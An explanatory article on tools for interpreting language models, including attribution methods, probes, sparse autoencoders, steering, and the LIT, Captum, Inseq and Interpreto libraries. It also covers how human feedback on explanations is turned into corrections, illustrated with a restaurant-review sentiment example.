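# Tools for explaining and analysing language models and feeding human corrections back

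## How language models are explained and how people correct them

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is in a passage of text. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the passage and repeating the calculation. Chatbots and many translators and text classifiers run on such models. A model learns its rules from a large body of text, rather than having them written by programmers, and stores them as millions or billions of numbers. People can't understand these numbers by reading them one by one, so researchers have built methods and software to show why a model produced a particular output. This work is called explainable AI or interpretability, and *mechanistic interpretability* is the branch that studies the computation inside the network.

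Explaining a model does not correct it. A developer who learns that a spam filter relies on the sender's time zone still has to change the filter. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that much interpretability research stops at the explanation. They blame incentives, since reviewers accept papers for a new method without asking how the findings could be used. They also note that the methods demand specialist knowledge and that most need direct access to a model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for proprietary models. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

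### How a model turns text into an output

Suppose a restaurant chain uses a language model to sort customer reviews. The software gives the model the text "The soup was cold but the waiter was lovely. Sentiment:" and takes the model's next word, "positive", as the answer. A manager thinks cold soup should outweigh a pleasant waiter, and wants to know where the answer came from and how to change it.

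The software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design, the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so the numbers for "cold" can reflect that the word describes soup. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Each block adds its results to the numbers it received. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, such as 70% for "positive" and 25% for "negative".

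A model's *weights* are the numbers inside its blocks. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every review. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes inside its layers while it processes one text, so the soup review produces one set and the next review another. A change to the weights stays in the model, but a change to the activations lasts only as long as somebody keeps applying it.

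A *gradient* measures how much an output would change if some number earlier in the computation changed very slightly. During training, the software measures the model's error with a formula called the loss, computes the gradient of the loss for each weight, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Explanation methods use the same calculation to measure how sensitive the probability of "positive" is to the numbers for "lovely" or "cold".

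*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as five thousand reviews that the manager has labelled. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can update all the weights or, with less computation, train a small number of added ones and freeze the rest. Updating all the weights can make the model lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

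Developers use *preference training* for qualities that have no single right label. People compare two responses and mark the better one. For example, one reply to the customer might apologise for the soup, while the other only thanks them for praising the waiter. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. Ostermann and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models follow instructions more reliably but often changes their behaviour broadly. This is a drawback for a manager who wants to change only one judgement about soup.

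### What an explanation can show

*Attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method is to delete a token and run the model again. If removing "lovely" lowers the probability of "positive" from 70% to 20%, that word contributed a lot. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the other families of methods: some use gradients, some fit a simple model to the language model's behaviour around a single text, some average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens, and some use the weights that the attention blocks give to each position. All of these methods have difficulty when words matter jointly. For example, "cold" is a complaint about soup but praise for a beer, and a single score for "cold" cannot show how its effect depends on the other word.

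An attribution can also be convincing and wrong. Sun separates plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks sensible to people, from faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what the model computed. A display that highlights "lovely" will satisfy most readers even if the model relied on the length of the review. Sun warns that such explanations give users unjustified confidence and hide faults. People trying to correct the model may also spend their effort on a fault it does not have.

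*Probing* looks at activations instead of the input. To find out whether a model's tenth layer carries information about sentiment, a researcher runs a thousand labelled reviews through the model, saves the activations at that layer, and trains a small classifier, the *probe*, to predict the label from them. The model stays frozen. Probes take little compute to train, and researchers can train one per layer to see where a property is easiest to read. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. To establish that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the activations, for instance by setting them to zero or replacing them with activations from another text, and see whether the output changes.

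A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that responds to something a person can name. Sometimes a feature is a single neuron, which is one of the numbers inside a feed-forward block. According to Zhang and colleagues, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads them over combinations of neurons. A feature is then a *direction*, a particular mixture of many activations that rises and falls with, say, complaints about food.

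Researchers can also use directions to intervene in a model through *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model is writing. One common method is to use the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", as the direction. The manager's engineers could do the same with delighted and disappointed reviews. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, report that steering directions work inconsistently on texts unlike the ones they came from and can disturb unrelated behaviour.

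*Sparse autoencoders* find features without anyone naming the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers attach to one site in a frozen model and train to reconstruct the activations there, using only a few features at a time from a very large set. The set typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as there are numbers in the activations. People or other models then name each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongly active, or at the words it makes more likely. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature that promotes "Food" and "food". For the soup review, such a tool might list "temperature of dishes" and "praise for staff". The list needs some caution because some features never become active, broad features can absorb rarer and more specific ones, and a concept can split over several features when the set grows. Where the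 reconstructed activations differ from the originals, the features describe a slightly different model from the one in use.

*Visualisation* presents these results in a form people can read. Attribution scores usually appear as coloured highlighting over the text or as a bar for each word. Huang and colleagues describe other displays: plots that show features as points, with similar features close together; grids that show which word each layer would predict if the computation stopped there; and diagrams with arrows that show how information moves from layer to layer. The display limits the feedback readers can give, since people who see highlighted words will comment on words.

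### Explain, collect feedback, update

Research on using such displays to repair models predates the chatbots. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) survey it in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*. (NLP, natural language processing, is the field of computing that deals with human language.) They define *explanation-based debugging* as fixing a trained model, or at least reducing its faults, with feedback that people give in response to explanations. They count as bugs both wrong predictions and any associations that will lead to wrong predictions later, so a model can have a bug while all its answers are still right.

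The system shows people explanations, they respond, and the developers use the responses to update the model. The cycle can then repeat with new explanations. The people who respond may be the developers themselves, experts such as doctors who check a classifier of medical records, or ordinary users of a finished product. Most studies in the survey explain single predictions. These explanations show detail but take a lot of reading, while explanations of the whole model are quicker to read but tend to miss less obvious faults.

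The survey's worked example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), in which a classifier sorted internet newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It labelled 94.0% of held-out messages correctly, but only 57.3% of pages in a new collection of websites about the same two subjects, with 819 pages for each, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations showed that accuracy fell because the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism group.

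The explanations came from LIME, an attribution method that the same authors introduced. LIME makes many copies of a message, each with random words missing, and records the classifier's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that scores a handful of words, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

Ribeiro and his co-authors recruited ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They needed no knowledge of machine learning and did not know that the website collection existed. Each person saw explanations of the classifier's predictions for ten messages, with ten words in each explanation, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained, producing one new classifier per person. Five more people then examined each of the ten classifiers, which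 led to fifty new ones, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the websites rose with each round. A person took 3.6 minutes per round on average, so each final classifier took just under eleven minutes of human work. When the software picked ten messages that covered the important words without repetition, people removed about 200 words over the three rounds, compared with 157 when the messages were random, and the resulting classifiers performed better.

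Participants without training largely agreed on which words to remove. Of the 200 or so words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the participants. However, the experiment had no group that picked words without seeing explanations, so it doesn't show how much LIME helped beyond what people already knew about religion and e-mail headers. The fault was also crude, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report the criticism that simple text cleaning could remove bugs of this kind without human involvement. The classifier's only input was individual words, so deleting a word removed all its influence. A pretrained language model has already learned about the word from other text, so the same deletion is likely to help less.

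### Kinds of feedback and kinds of update

Marking words is one of several ways to respond. The table lists the main ones in the survey, using the restaurant review as an example. Some of the 15 studies used more than one.

| Form of feedback | What the person does | With the soup review | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Confirms or corrects a label | Changes "positive" to "negative" | 6 |
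| Words | Says which words are relevant | Marks "waiter" as irrelevant | 6 |
| Word scores | Adjusts how much a word counts | Raises the score of "cold" | 2 |
| Features | Judges a pattern inside the network | Rejects a neuron that responds to exclamation marks | 1 |
| Rules | Judges a rule about the model's behaviour | Objects that changing "was" to "is" should not flip the answer | 1 |
| Example scores | Rates training examples offered as the explanation | Marks a review of a cold beer as irrelevant | 1 |

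Two studies do not fit these forms. In one, people pointed to the parts of a table and a question that a model should attend to. In the other, they wrote out their reasoning in a structured sentence.

Participants in several experiments wanted to give more feedback than "right" or "wrong". One study cited in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) found that people were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not respond to them. However, lay people adjust numerical scores badly and tend to comment only on the few words that surprise them most. The survey also cites an early experiment in which annotators took twice as long when they marked the *rationale*, the words that justify a label, as when they gave the label alone. Rationales are also limited to words already in the text, so the manager can mark "cold" but cannot state that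 soup should be hot. A written explanation can state this, but developers need a way to turn it into training material.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the updates by what the feedback alters.

Some systems let people change the model's parameters, or weights, directly. A person drags a bar for a word, which changes the corresponding weight without retraining. All four studies that did this used Naive Bayes, an old, simple classifier that keeps a separate, readable weight for each word and class. In one study, the software raised a word's weight by 20% for the class the person said it supported and lowered it by 20% for the other. This worked, but nobody could say why 20% was the right amount. A large language model has no single weight for each word that a person could adjust this way.

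Changing the *data* was much more common, with eleven studies. Developers corrected wrong labels, deleted words as in the newsgroup experiment, or added examples that break a misleading association, and then retrained the model. In some of these studies, the explanation was a set of training examples picked by methods such as influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change without a given example. Since only the data changes, the approach works with any model, but it requires retraining.

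The remaining method is to change the *training process*, which four studies did. Developers can switch off features that people have rejected and retrain with the rest, or they can use explanation regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that penalises attributions for differing from human rationales. No study had compared these techniques to find which best suits a given task or model.

### The position in 2021

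The evidence behind this scheme was narrow. Thirteen of the 15 studies dealt with text classification, largely because people without linguistic training can understand explanations of it and respond to them. Only two used pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by present standards. Both used them to label text, and none of the 15 studies corrected a chatbot. Every experiment was in English, five used the same newsgroup data, and four simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from people. Feedback brought only minor gains when the model was already reasonably good.

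Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that no study had added up the resources needed for all three steps. This matters most for large models, where generating explanations and retraining both take a lot of resources. They had not seen the method widely used outside research. As one remedy, they proposed building feedback into visualisation software that people already had, such as the Language Interpretability Tool, so that users who spotted a fault there could act on it.

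### How far a correction reaches

"The user can correct the model" may describe very different arrangements, depending on which part of the system the user's edit changes.

A *correction to the explanation* changes what the tool displays but not the model itself. For example, the manager sees a feature named "bad food", notices that it responds only to temperature, and renames it. The next user will interpret the feature more accurately, but the model will still classify the soup review as positive. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left such work out of their survey because it doesn't change the model. These corrections are useful, but they can give the impression that someone has fixed the underlying problem.

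A *correction at inference* (while a trained model is running) changes the model's outputs but not its weights. The manager might add "Judge the food before the service" to the prompt, or have an engineer steer the activations away from praise for staff. Ostermann and colleagues consider it a strength of both methods that anyone can undo them immediately. However, the correction works only where somebody applies it, so a second branch of the chain that runs the same model without the added instruction or the steering will still get "positive".

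A *correction to the weights* changes the trained model itself, through the data, the loss or the parameters. All three kinds of update in the 2021 survey belong here. Every copy of the new model includes the correction, so no separate tool is needed to keep applying it. However, it is harder to undo and may change answers that nobody meant to change. Corrected labels count as this kind of correction only after the model has been trained on them.

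Changing a model's activations and editing its weights can have the same effect on its outputs. Suppose an engineer sets a neuron's activation to zero on every run, and a colleague instead sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero and saves the file. The two models will give identical outputs, but only the colleague's change will still be there when someone else loads the model.

Changing a model at a deeper level does not guarantee a better result. A fine-tuned model can keep its fault or pick up a new one, and a sentence in the prompt may be enough. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

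Huang and colleagues classify eleven recent interfaces to model internals, two of which work on image generators. Seven let users make changes as well as view the internals, by steering or by editing activations and components. None gives access to the model's parameters. Only three are for people without technical training, and two of those are view-only. The third, TalkTuner, shows users what a chatbot's activations encode about their demographic attributes and lets them change it, which is a correction at inference.

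## The Learning Interpretability Tool

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni wanted feedback built into software that people already used, and they named LIT, a program Google released in 2020. According to Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, developers often needed separate programs to find out where a model does badly, why it made a particular prediction and how it reacts to a changed input, and switching between them could take days. LIT puts all of this on one page in a web browser, and it is free and open source.

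The "L" now stands for "Learning". According to PAIR's *Releases*, the developers renamed the tool in version 0.5 because it had come to support images and tables as well as text. (PAIR, short for People + AI Research, is the Google group that develops it.)

### Connecting a model and a dataset

A developer connects a model to LIT by writing a short Python script. The script wraps the model in a class with a `predict()` function, wraps the data in a second class and passes both to LIT's server. Each class also includes a *spec*, a list of its fields and their types. For the restaurant reviews, the dataset's spec would list a text and a label. The model's spec would list the text as input and a set of probabilities as output, with a pointer to the label that the probabilities should match. LIT uses these specs to determine which views it can display.

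The model can come from any framework that runs from Python, or run on a remote server. LIT does not extract the model's internal numbers itself, so the developer's code has to return any that a view needs. PAIR's *Components and Features* lists the requirements, and the table gives the main ones.

| View | What the user sees | What the model must return |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Accuracy and similar scores, for all the data or a part of it | Predictions |
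| Embedding plot | Every text as a point in three dimensions, with similar texts close together | One list of activations per text |
| Attention | How strongly each token draws on each other token, for every layer | The attention weights |
| Salience map, by gradients | Attribution scores as coloured highlighting | Tokens and their gradients |
| Salience map, by LIME | The same, but slower to compute | Predictions |

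A developer can also load saved predictions without a running model. The user can then browse the data but can't test an edited review.

LIT suits datasets of moderate size. The 2020 version could handle about 10,000 examples at once, and PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* now gives a comfortable range of 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the machines.

### Linked views and slices

The views share one selection. If an engineer draws a loop around a cluster of points in the embedding plot, the data table highlights those reviews and the metrics table calculates the model's accuracy on them. The engineer can save the selection as a named *slice* for later use. PAIR's *UI Guide* also describes a comparison mode, in which the engineer pins one example and sees its results next to those of another. Loading two models duplicates the views in the same way, and the engineer can use a grid of the two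 models' answers to select every text on which the models disagree.

Slices can expose faults that no single example would reveal. Tenney and colleagues loaded a coreference model, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences from the Winogender dataset. Each sentence contains a pronoun that refers either to a person identified by occupation, such as "technician", or to another person, such as "customer". The researchers selected the occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers are women, then split the results by pronoun and by correct answer. When the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns but only 37.5% of female ones.

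Users can also test for a concept of their own with a method called TCAV. In PAIR's example, the user searches film reviews for "acting", "actor" or "actress" and saves the matches as a slice. LIT trains a linear classifier, in effect a probe, to separate the activations for these reviews from those for random ones. This gives a direction for the concept. LIT then calculates the share of reviews in a class for which a small step in that direction would raise the class's score. For positive reviews the share was about 0.9, well above the baseline from random concepts. Any set of examples will produce some direction, even a meaningless one, so LIT repeats the procedure with random sets and rejects a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from those of the random sets.

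### Testing a classifier with edited reviews

In the 2020 paper's sentiment example, a user checks whether a classifier built on BERT understands negation, using sentences from film reviews. The example shows how the user moves from a score to an explanation and then to a test.

The user starts by searching the data table for "not", which finds 56 sentences. The metrics table shows that the model classified all 56 correctly. This is surprisingly good, but the model could have used a shortcut, so the user opens one of the negative reviews: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps highlight "not" and "ultimate".

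This suggests that the model combines the two words, which the user can check by changing them. If the user deletes "not" in the datapoint editor and reruns the model, the prediction is strongly positive. Restoring "not" and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" gives "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie", which the model rates as mildly positive. Both predictions are as expected from a model that handles negation. An input edited in this way is called a *counterfactual*. It is better evidence than the highlighting because it shows what the model did when the words changed. However, two edits to one sentence are little evidence of how the model handles double negatives or sarcasm.

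LIT can produce counterfactuals in bulk. One generator replaces words using a list that the user types in, for example changing "great" to "terrible". Another translates a text into other languages and back to get a paraphrase. A third, HotFlip, uses gradients to look for a small word change that flips the prediction. The generated examples need checking, because a review in which "great" has become "terrible" probably needs a new label too. The user can change the label before adding the example to the dataset.

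### Debugging prompts with sequence salience

Version 1.1 added a view for chatbots, which write hundreds of tokens in response to a prompt that may run to several pages, whereas a classifier gives one answer per text. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. The user clicks part of the model's response, and LIT uses gradients to score every earlier token for its influence on that part. Scores for thousands of word fragments would be unreadable, so LIT adds them up by word, sentence, line or paragraph and colours the text accordingly. This can make long passages look more important than they are, although the developers' informal checks suggested that this was not a major problem.

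The main example is a prompt for recommending dishes. It contains three worked examples, each with a customer's tastes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation, followed by a new customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs, and a new dish, quiche Lorraine. The model's output correctly states that the tart contains eggs but still recommends it: "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

The developer sets the display to sentences and clicks on the recommendation. The darkest line in the worked examples is the analysis of an onion soup, with a note that the customer dislikes onions. The next line is "You have to try it," so somebody apparently pasted in the wrong recommendation. The developer corrects that line in the datapoint editor, LIT runs the model again, and the new answer is right.

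The developer spotted the contradiction by reading the highlighted passage. PAIR's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial on the same case, reports that the heat map looked largely the same after the fix. The scores showed which part of the prompt the model relied on but could not show whether that part was correct.

The developers' arithmetic example is less encouraging. A small version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, calculated a snack booth's earnings as $995 instead of $895. The heat map was spread almost evenly over the earlier steps. The developer guessed that calculator annotations in the prompt were interfering with the calculation and removed them. The heat map then concentrated on the right numbers, but the answer was still wrong, and a larger Gemma model also failed. A more focused heat map is therefore poor evidence that an edit has worked, and the user still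 has to check the output.

Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods do not causally predict what a model will do, and they offer the scores as hints about where to look. They demonstrate the tool on models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, but do not measure whether people find a faulty example faster with the heat map than by rereading the prompt. Rereading might well be enough for a prompt as short as the one about onion soup.

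Editing a prompt is a correction at inference, so the developer still has to copy the repaired prompt into the restaurant's application.

### Releases and maintenance

Version 1.3.1, released on 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024), was still the latest at the start of December 2026, according to the package tracker Ecosyste.ms (*lit-nlp*). Version 1.3 made LIT easier to run on Google Cloud and extended the list of models for prompt debugging to include Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

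Some work on the code has continued. In February 2026 another tracker, SourcePulse's *lit by PAIR-code*, showed a change to the code three weeks earlier and four proposed changes within 30 days. In August 2026 the repository was still open, whereas PAIR had archived two related tools, Facets and LLM Comparator. The project's description still reads "under active development by a small team", though LIT has not had a release in almost two years. A team adopting LIT now will probably have to write its own connection to a recent model.

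### What happens to a correction

Suppose the restaurant manager finds the soup review in LIT with the label "positive" and wants to change it to "negative". The datapoint editor saves the change as a new example, because LIT never overwrites an existing one. The dataset now contains the same review twice, with opposite labels. The model has not changed and will still predict "positive".

The new example is also easy to lose. LIT keeps it in the server's memory, and writes it to disk only if the developer has set the server up to do so or the user exports it. There are three ways to export:

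- The user can copy or download the data table as a CSV file, a plain format that any spreadsheet opens. A "show generated" switch limits the table to new and edited examples, and the user can add the model's predictions as extra columns.
- The user can type a file path in the settings menu, and the server saves the dataset there. This works only if the developer has written a save function for that dataset.
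- In a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, the developer's code can read the selected examples directly.

The remaining steps happen outside the interface. The developer has to remove the old version of the review, add the corrected one to the training data and run a training script. The new model then needs its own connection to LIT, where the user can compare it with the old one. The data in LIT are usually the evaluation set, so once the developer trains on a corrected example, it can no longer serve as a fair test of the new model.

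PAIR's FAQ describes LIT as primarily a tool for evaluating finished models, with no official training functions. Developers may add a training method to their own model class, and several of PAIR's demonstrations do so with the standard `model.fit()` command of Keras, a machine-learning library. That saves some code, but the developer still has to call the method and decide which examples to give it. The launch announcement, *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (Wexler and Tenney, 2020), suggested that a user who finds a bias could then apply MinDiff, a separate training technique for reducing unequal treatment of groups.

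Users cannot record some objections in the export. The salience map lets a user choose a method and read the scores, but PAIR's guide describes no way to mark a highlighted word as irrelevant. A manager who thinks that "lovely" counts for too much has to express this indirectly, by writing reviews in which lovely waiters serve bad food and labelling them "negative".

The interface lets users change one thing that directly affects answers, the classification threshold. For a classifier with two classes, a slider sets how high the probability of "positive" must be before LIT counts a review as positive. Users can set different thresholds for different groups of examples, and LIT can calculate the best values from the labels and how serious each kind of mistake is. This changes the classifications in LIT but not the model's probabilities, and the developer would have to build the new threshold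 into the restaurant's own software.

Ecco, an open-source Python library from 2021, runs in notebooks and displays attributions, groups of neurons that become active together, and the words that each layer would predict. One of its demonstrations resembles the negation test: attributions highlight the word "weakness" in a film review that the model has wrongly called negative, and replacing it with "inclination" turns the prediction positive. Ecco's documentation describes the library as "not concerned with training or fine-tuning models". LIT has no training functions either, but unlike Ecco, it stores the edited text as a labelled example that a developer can export and train on.

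## Attribution libraries: Captum, Inseq and Interpreto

The coloured highlighting in LIT displays scores from an attribution method. Developers who want more methods, or want the scores as numbers in their own code, can call a free, open-source Python library such as Captum, Inseq or Interpreto. Of these three, Captum covers the widest range of models and methods, Inseq specialises in generated text, and Interpreto combines attribution with an analysis of the model's activations. None of them has a function that updates the model based on a user's objection to an explanation.

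### Calculating the scores

Most attribution methods are either perturbation methods, which change the input and run the model again, or gradient methods. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreto* that the two are closely related, since a gradient measures the effect of an infinitely small change.

Ferrando and colleagues give the formulas for three common methods. In the table, f(x) is the output the user wants to explain, such as the model's score for "positive", and xᵢ is the part of the input that receives the attribution score.

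| Method | Family | Score for part i |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Perturbation | f(x) − f(x without part i) |
| Gradient × input | Gradient | xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at b + α(x − b) |

Integrated gradients needs a *baseline*, b, which is an input meant to carry no information, such as all zeros. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the real input (α = 1), then multiplies that average by the difference between the real input and the baseline. In a language model, the software does this for every number in a token's list and adds up the results.

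The methods can disagree even about a model as simple as f = x₁ × x₂. At the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is 3, because a small increase in x₁ raises the output by three times as much, and the gradient for x₂ is 2. Gradient × input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂, which add up to 12, twice the output. Occlusion also gives 6 for each if removing an input means setting it to zero, because the output then falls from 6 to 0.

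With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 3 and 3. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the inputs are 2α and 3α. The gradient for x₁ is then 3α, which averages 1.5, and 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and 3 × 1 = 3. The scores add up to 6 because integrated gradients always divides up the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*.

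SHAP, a family of methods based on game theory, also gives 3 and 3 here. It adds the parts of the input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part contributes. If x₁ comes first, it adds nothing and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing and x₁ then adds 6. A long text has too many orders to try, so a version called KernelSHAP estimates the averages from a sample of copies of the text with parts missing.

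Splitting the credit equally is a convention. Neither input has any effect without the other, yet a model that adds two independent contributions could get the same scores. The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 2 and 3 for the same model and input. For text, the user has to choose a baseline that represents "no information", and no sentence is obviously neutral.

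Integrated gradients helps with *saturation*, one of the problems that Ferrando and colleagues list for plain gradients. If a classifier gives a review a 99.9% probability of being positive, small changes to "lovely" barely affect that probability, so the word's gradient is close to zero even if it determined the prediction. Integrated gradients also measures gradients at points nearer the baseline, where the probability is still closer to 50%.

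The software estimates the average from the gradient at a limited number of points. In the example above, four evenly spaced points (α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) would give 3.75 for each input, or 7.5 in total instead of 6. Captum reports this gap, 1.5, as the *convergence delta*. *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the project's description of version 0.9, advises users to add more points when the delta is large. A small delta shows that the arithmetic is accurate, but the baseline may still be a poor choice.

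The same description applies several methods to a tiny network with three inputs. For one of the two examples, integrated gradients gives the first input a score of exactly 0 and the second −0.22. GradientSHAP, which averages over random baselines and adds noise, gives −0.39 and −0.28, so the first input's score is now the larger of the two in magnitude. Under both methods, the third input matters most by far. Users can probably trust a large difference between scores more than the exact order of small scores.

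Which family a developer can use often depends on their access to the model. Perturbation needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a commercial model accessed over the internet, whereas gradients require the weights. According to Poché and colleagues, one explanation typically requires 10 to 100 runs of the model for perturbation, or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, and takes seconds in either case.

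### Explaining generated text

Each token in a chatbot's reply needs its own set of attribution scores. The scores form a grid with a column for each generated token and a row for each earlier token, including the model's own output so far.

*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "To innovate, one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" contributes strongly to the start of the idiom, which the model begins with a probability of only 0.5. After that, the attribution scores shift to the earlier words of the idiom itself. A user who looked only at the scores for "box" would see that it follows from "outside the", but would miss the contribution of "innovate" to the start of the phrase.

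Large grids are hard to read, so Interpreto displays the text and lets the user click an output token to see its scores. In one example, clicking "models" in "for HF language models" shows that the preceding word, "language", had the most influence. Attribution requires only a finished text, which the model need not have written, so a developer can supply a sentence the model should have written and see which words in the prompt make it more or less likely.

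Ordinary attribution also mixes different reasons for a word. Take the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". The model might continue with "barking" partly because the grammar calls for a verb ending in "-ing" and partly because dogs bark. *Contrastive attribution* separates these by explaining why the model preferred one word to another. Instead of the gradient of the probability of "barking", the software takes the gradient of the difference between two probabilities:

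p("barking") − p("crying")

"Crying" fits the grammar too, so the words that require an "-ing" form raise both probabilities and their effects largely cancel out, leaving mostly the contribution of "dog". Sarti and colleagues apply the same method to a model that translates English into Italian, asking why it wrote the masculine "il" instead of the feminine "la". The word "manager" received a high score, which suggests that the model inferred a man from the job title. The restaurant's manager could use the method to ask why the model answered "positive" rather than "negative" for the soup review.

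Inseq can also check whether a chatbot used the documents it was given, with a method called PECoRe. PECoRe first finds the generated words whose predictions change when the documents are missing, then uses contrastive attribution to find the passages responsible. In a demonstration, a small model received several Wikipedia passages and answered a question about Hawaii. The passages influenced the model's references to its sources and a remark about the population of other islands, but not the answer itself. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the answer, so they asked again without the documents, and it still answered correctly. If the answer had been wrong, replacing the Wikipedia passages might not have corrected it.

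### Captum's range and Inseq's methods

Captum works with any model built in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, so it can explain image classifiers and models of tabular data as well as language models. It can score individual neurons or whole layers instead of words, and estimate which training examples influenced a prediction. Its developer, Meta AI (2021), added concept-based methods and robustness tests in version 0.4.

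*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced functions for chatbots and similar models. The developer writes a template with blanks and supplies two values for each blank, one to explain and one as the baseline. The release notes for version 0.7, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", with the baseline values "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her". Captum tries mixtures of the two sets of values and calculates how much each substitution affects the model's continuation.

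Unlike deleting words, this keeps the sentence grammatical and lets the developer choose a specific comparison. A high score for "Dave" means that the model would have suggested different interests for Sarah, which is a direct test for gender bias. However, some combinations make little sense, such as "Dave ... Her personal interests" or "Palm Coast, WA". Developers can avoid these by grouping blanks so that they change together.

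Captum 0.8 added gradient methods for language models and made perturbation faster by reusing calculations for the parts of the prompt that stay the same. After that version, the project retired Captum Insights, its interactive display, so people without programming skills now need somebody to build an interface for them. XMD, a system for retraining classifiers on people's feedback, provides such an interface and uses Captum as one component.

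One Captum feature, *stochastic gates*, does take part in training. Since version 0.6, developers have been able to add these gates to a network, where they learn to shut off inputs the network does not need. Training determines which gates close, so a person cannot use them to reject an input.

Inseq uses Captum for many of its calculations and adds features for analysing text generation. It handles both chatbots and translation models, where a word can depend on both the source sentence and the translation so far. The 2024 version offers eleven methods, including several that were designed for language models and that no other toolkit supported at the time. For example, Value Zeroing blanks out a token's contribution inside an attention block instead of deleting the token from the text. Inseq can run on models whose weights have been compressed to 4 or 8 bits each, or on models spread over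 several machines, which makes it practical to analyse large models. Alongside the attribution scores, it can report how certain the model was at each step.

Sarti and colleagues cite other researchers who used scores from Inseq's methods to select the examples in a translation prompt, to try to reduce gender bias in the output. The researchers made this correction at inference, using their own code.

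### Interpreto and its concept pipeline

Interpreto is the newest of the three. IRT Saint Exupéry, a research institute in Toulouse, led its development with industrial partners including Renault and Thales. It works with text models from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. One team has used it in a case study on aviation notices.

The paper lists ten attribution methods. Four use perturbation: occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol, which measures how much each part of the input contributes to variation in the output. Six use gradients: saliency (the plain gradient), integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, and three methods that add noise to the input and combine the resulting gradients in different ways. Gradient × input is a setting that is on by default.

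Interpreto users can choose whether an explanation scores tokens, words (the default) or sentences, a setting called *granularity*. They can also choose which output to explain, and the default is the model's raw scores for the classes instead of the probabilities. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a word that only strengthens "negative" would also appear to count against "positive".

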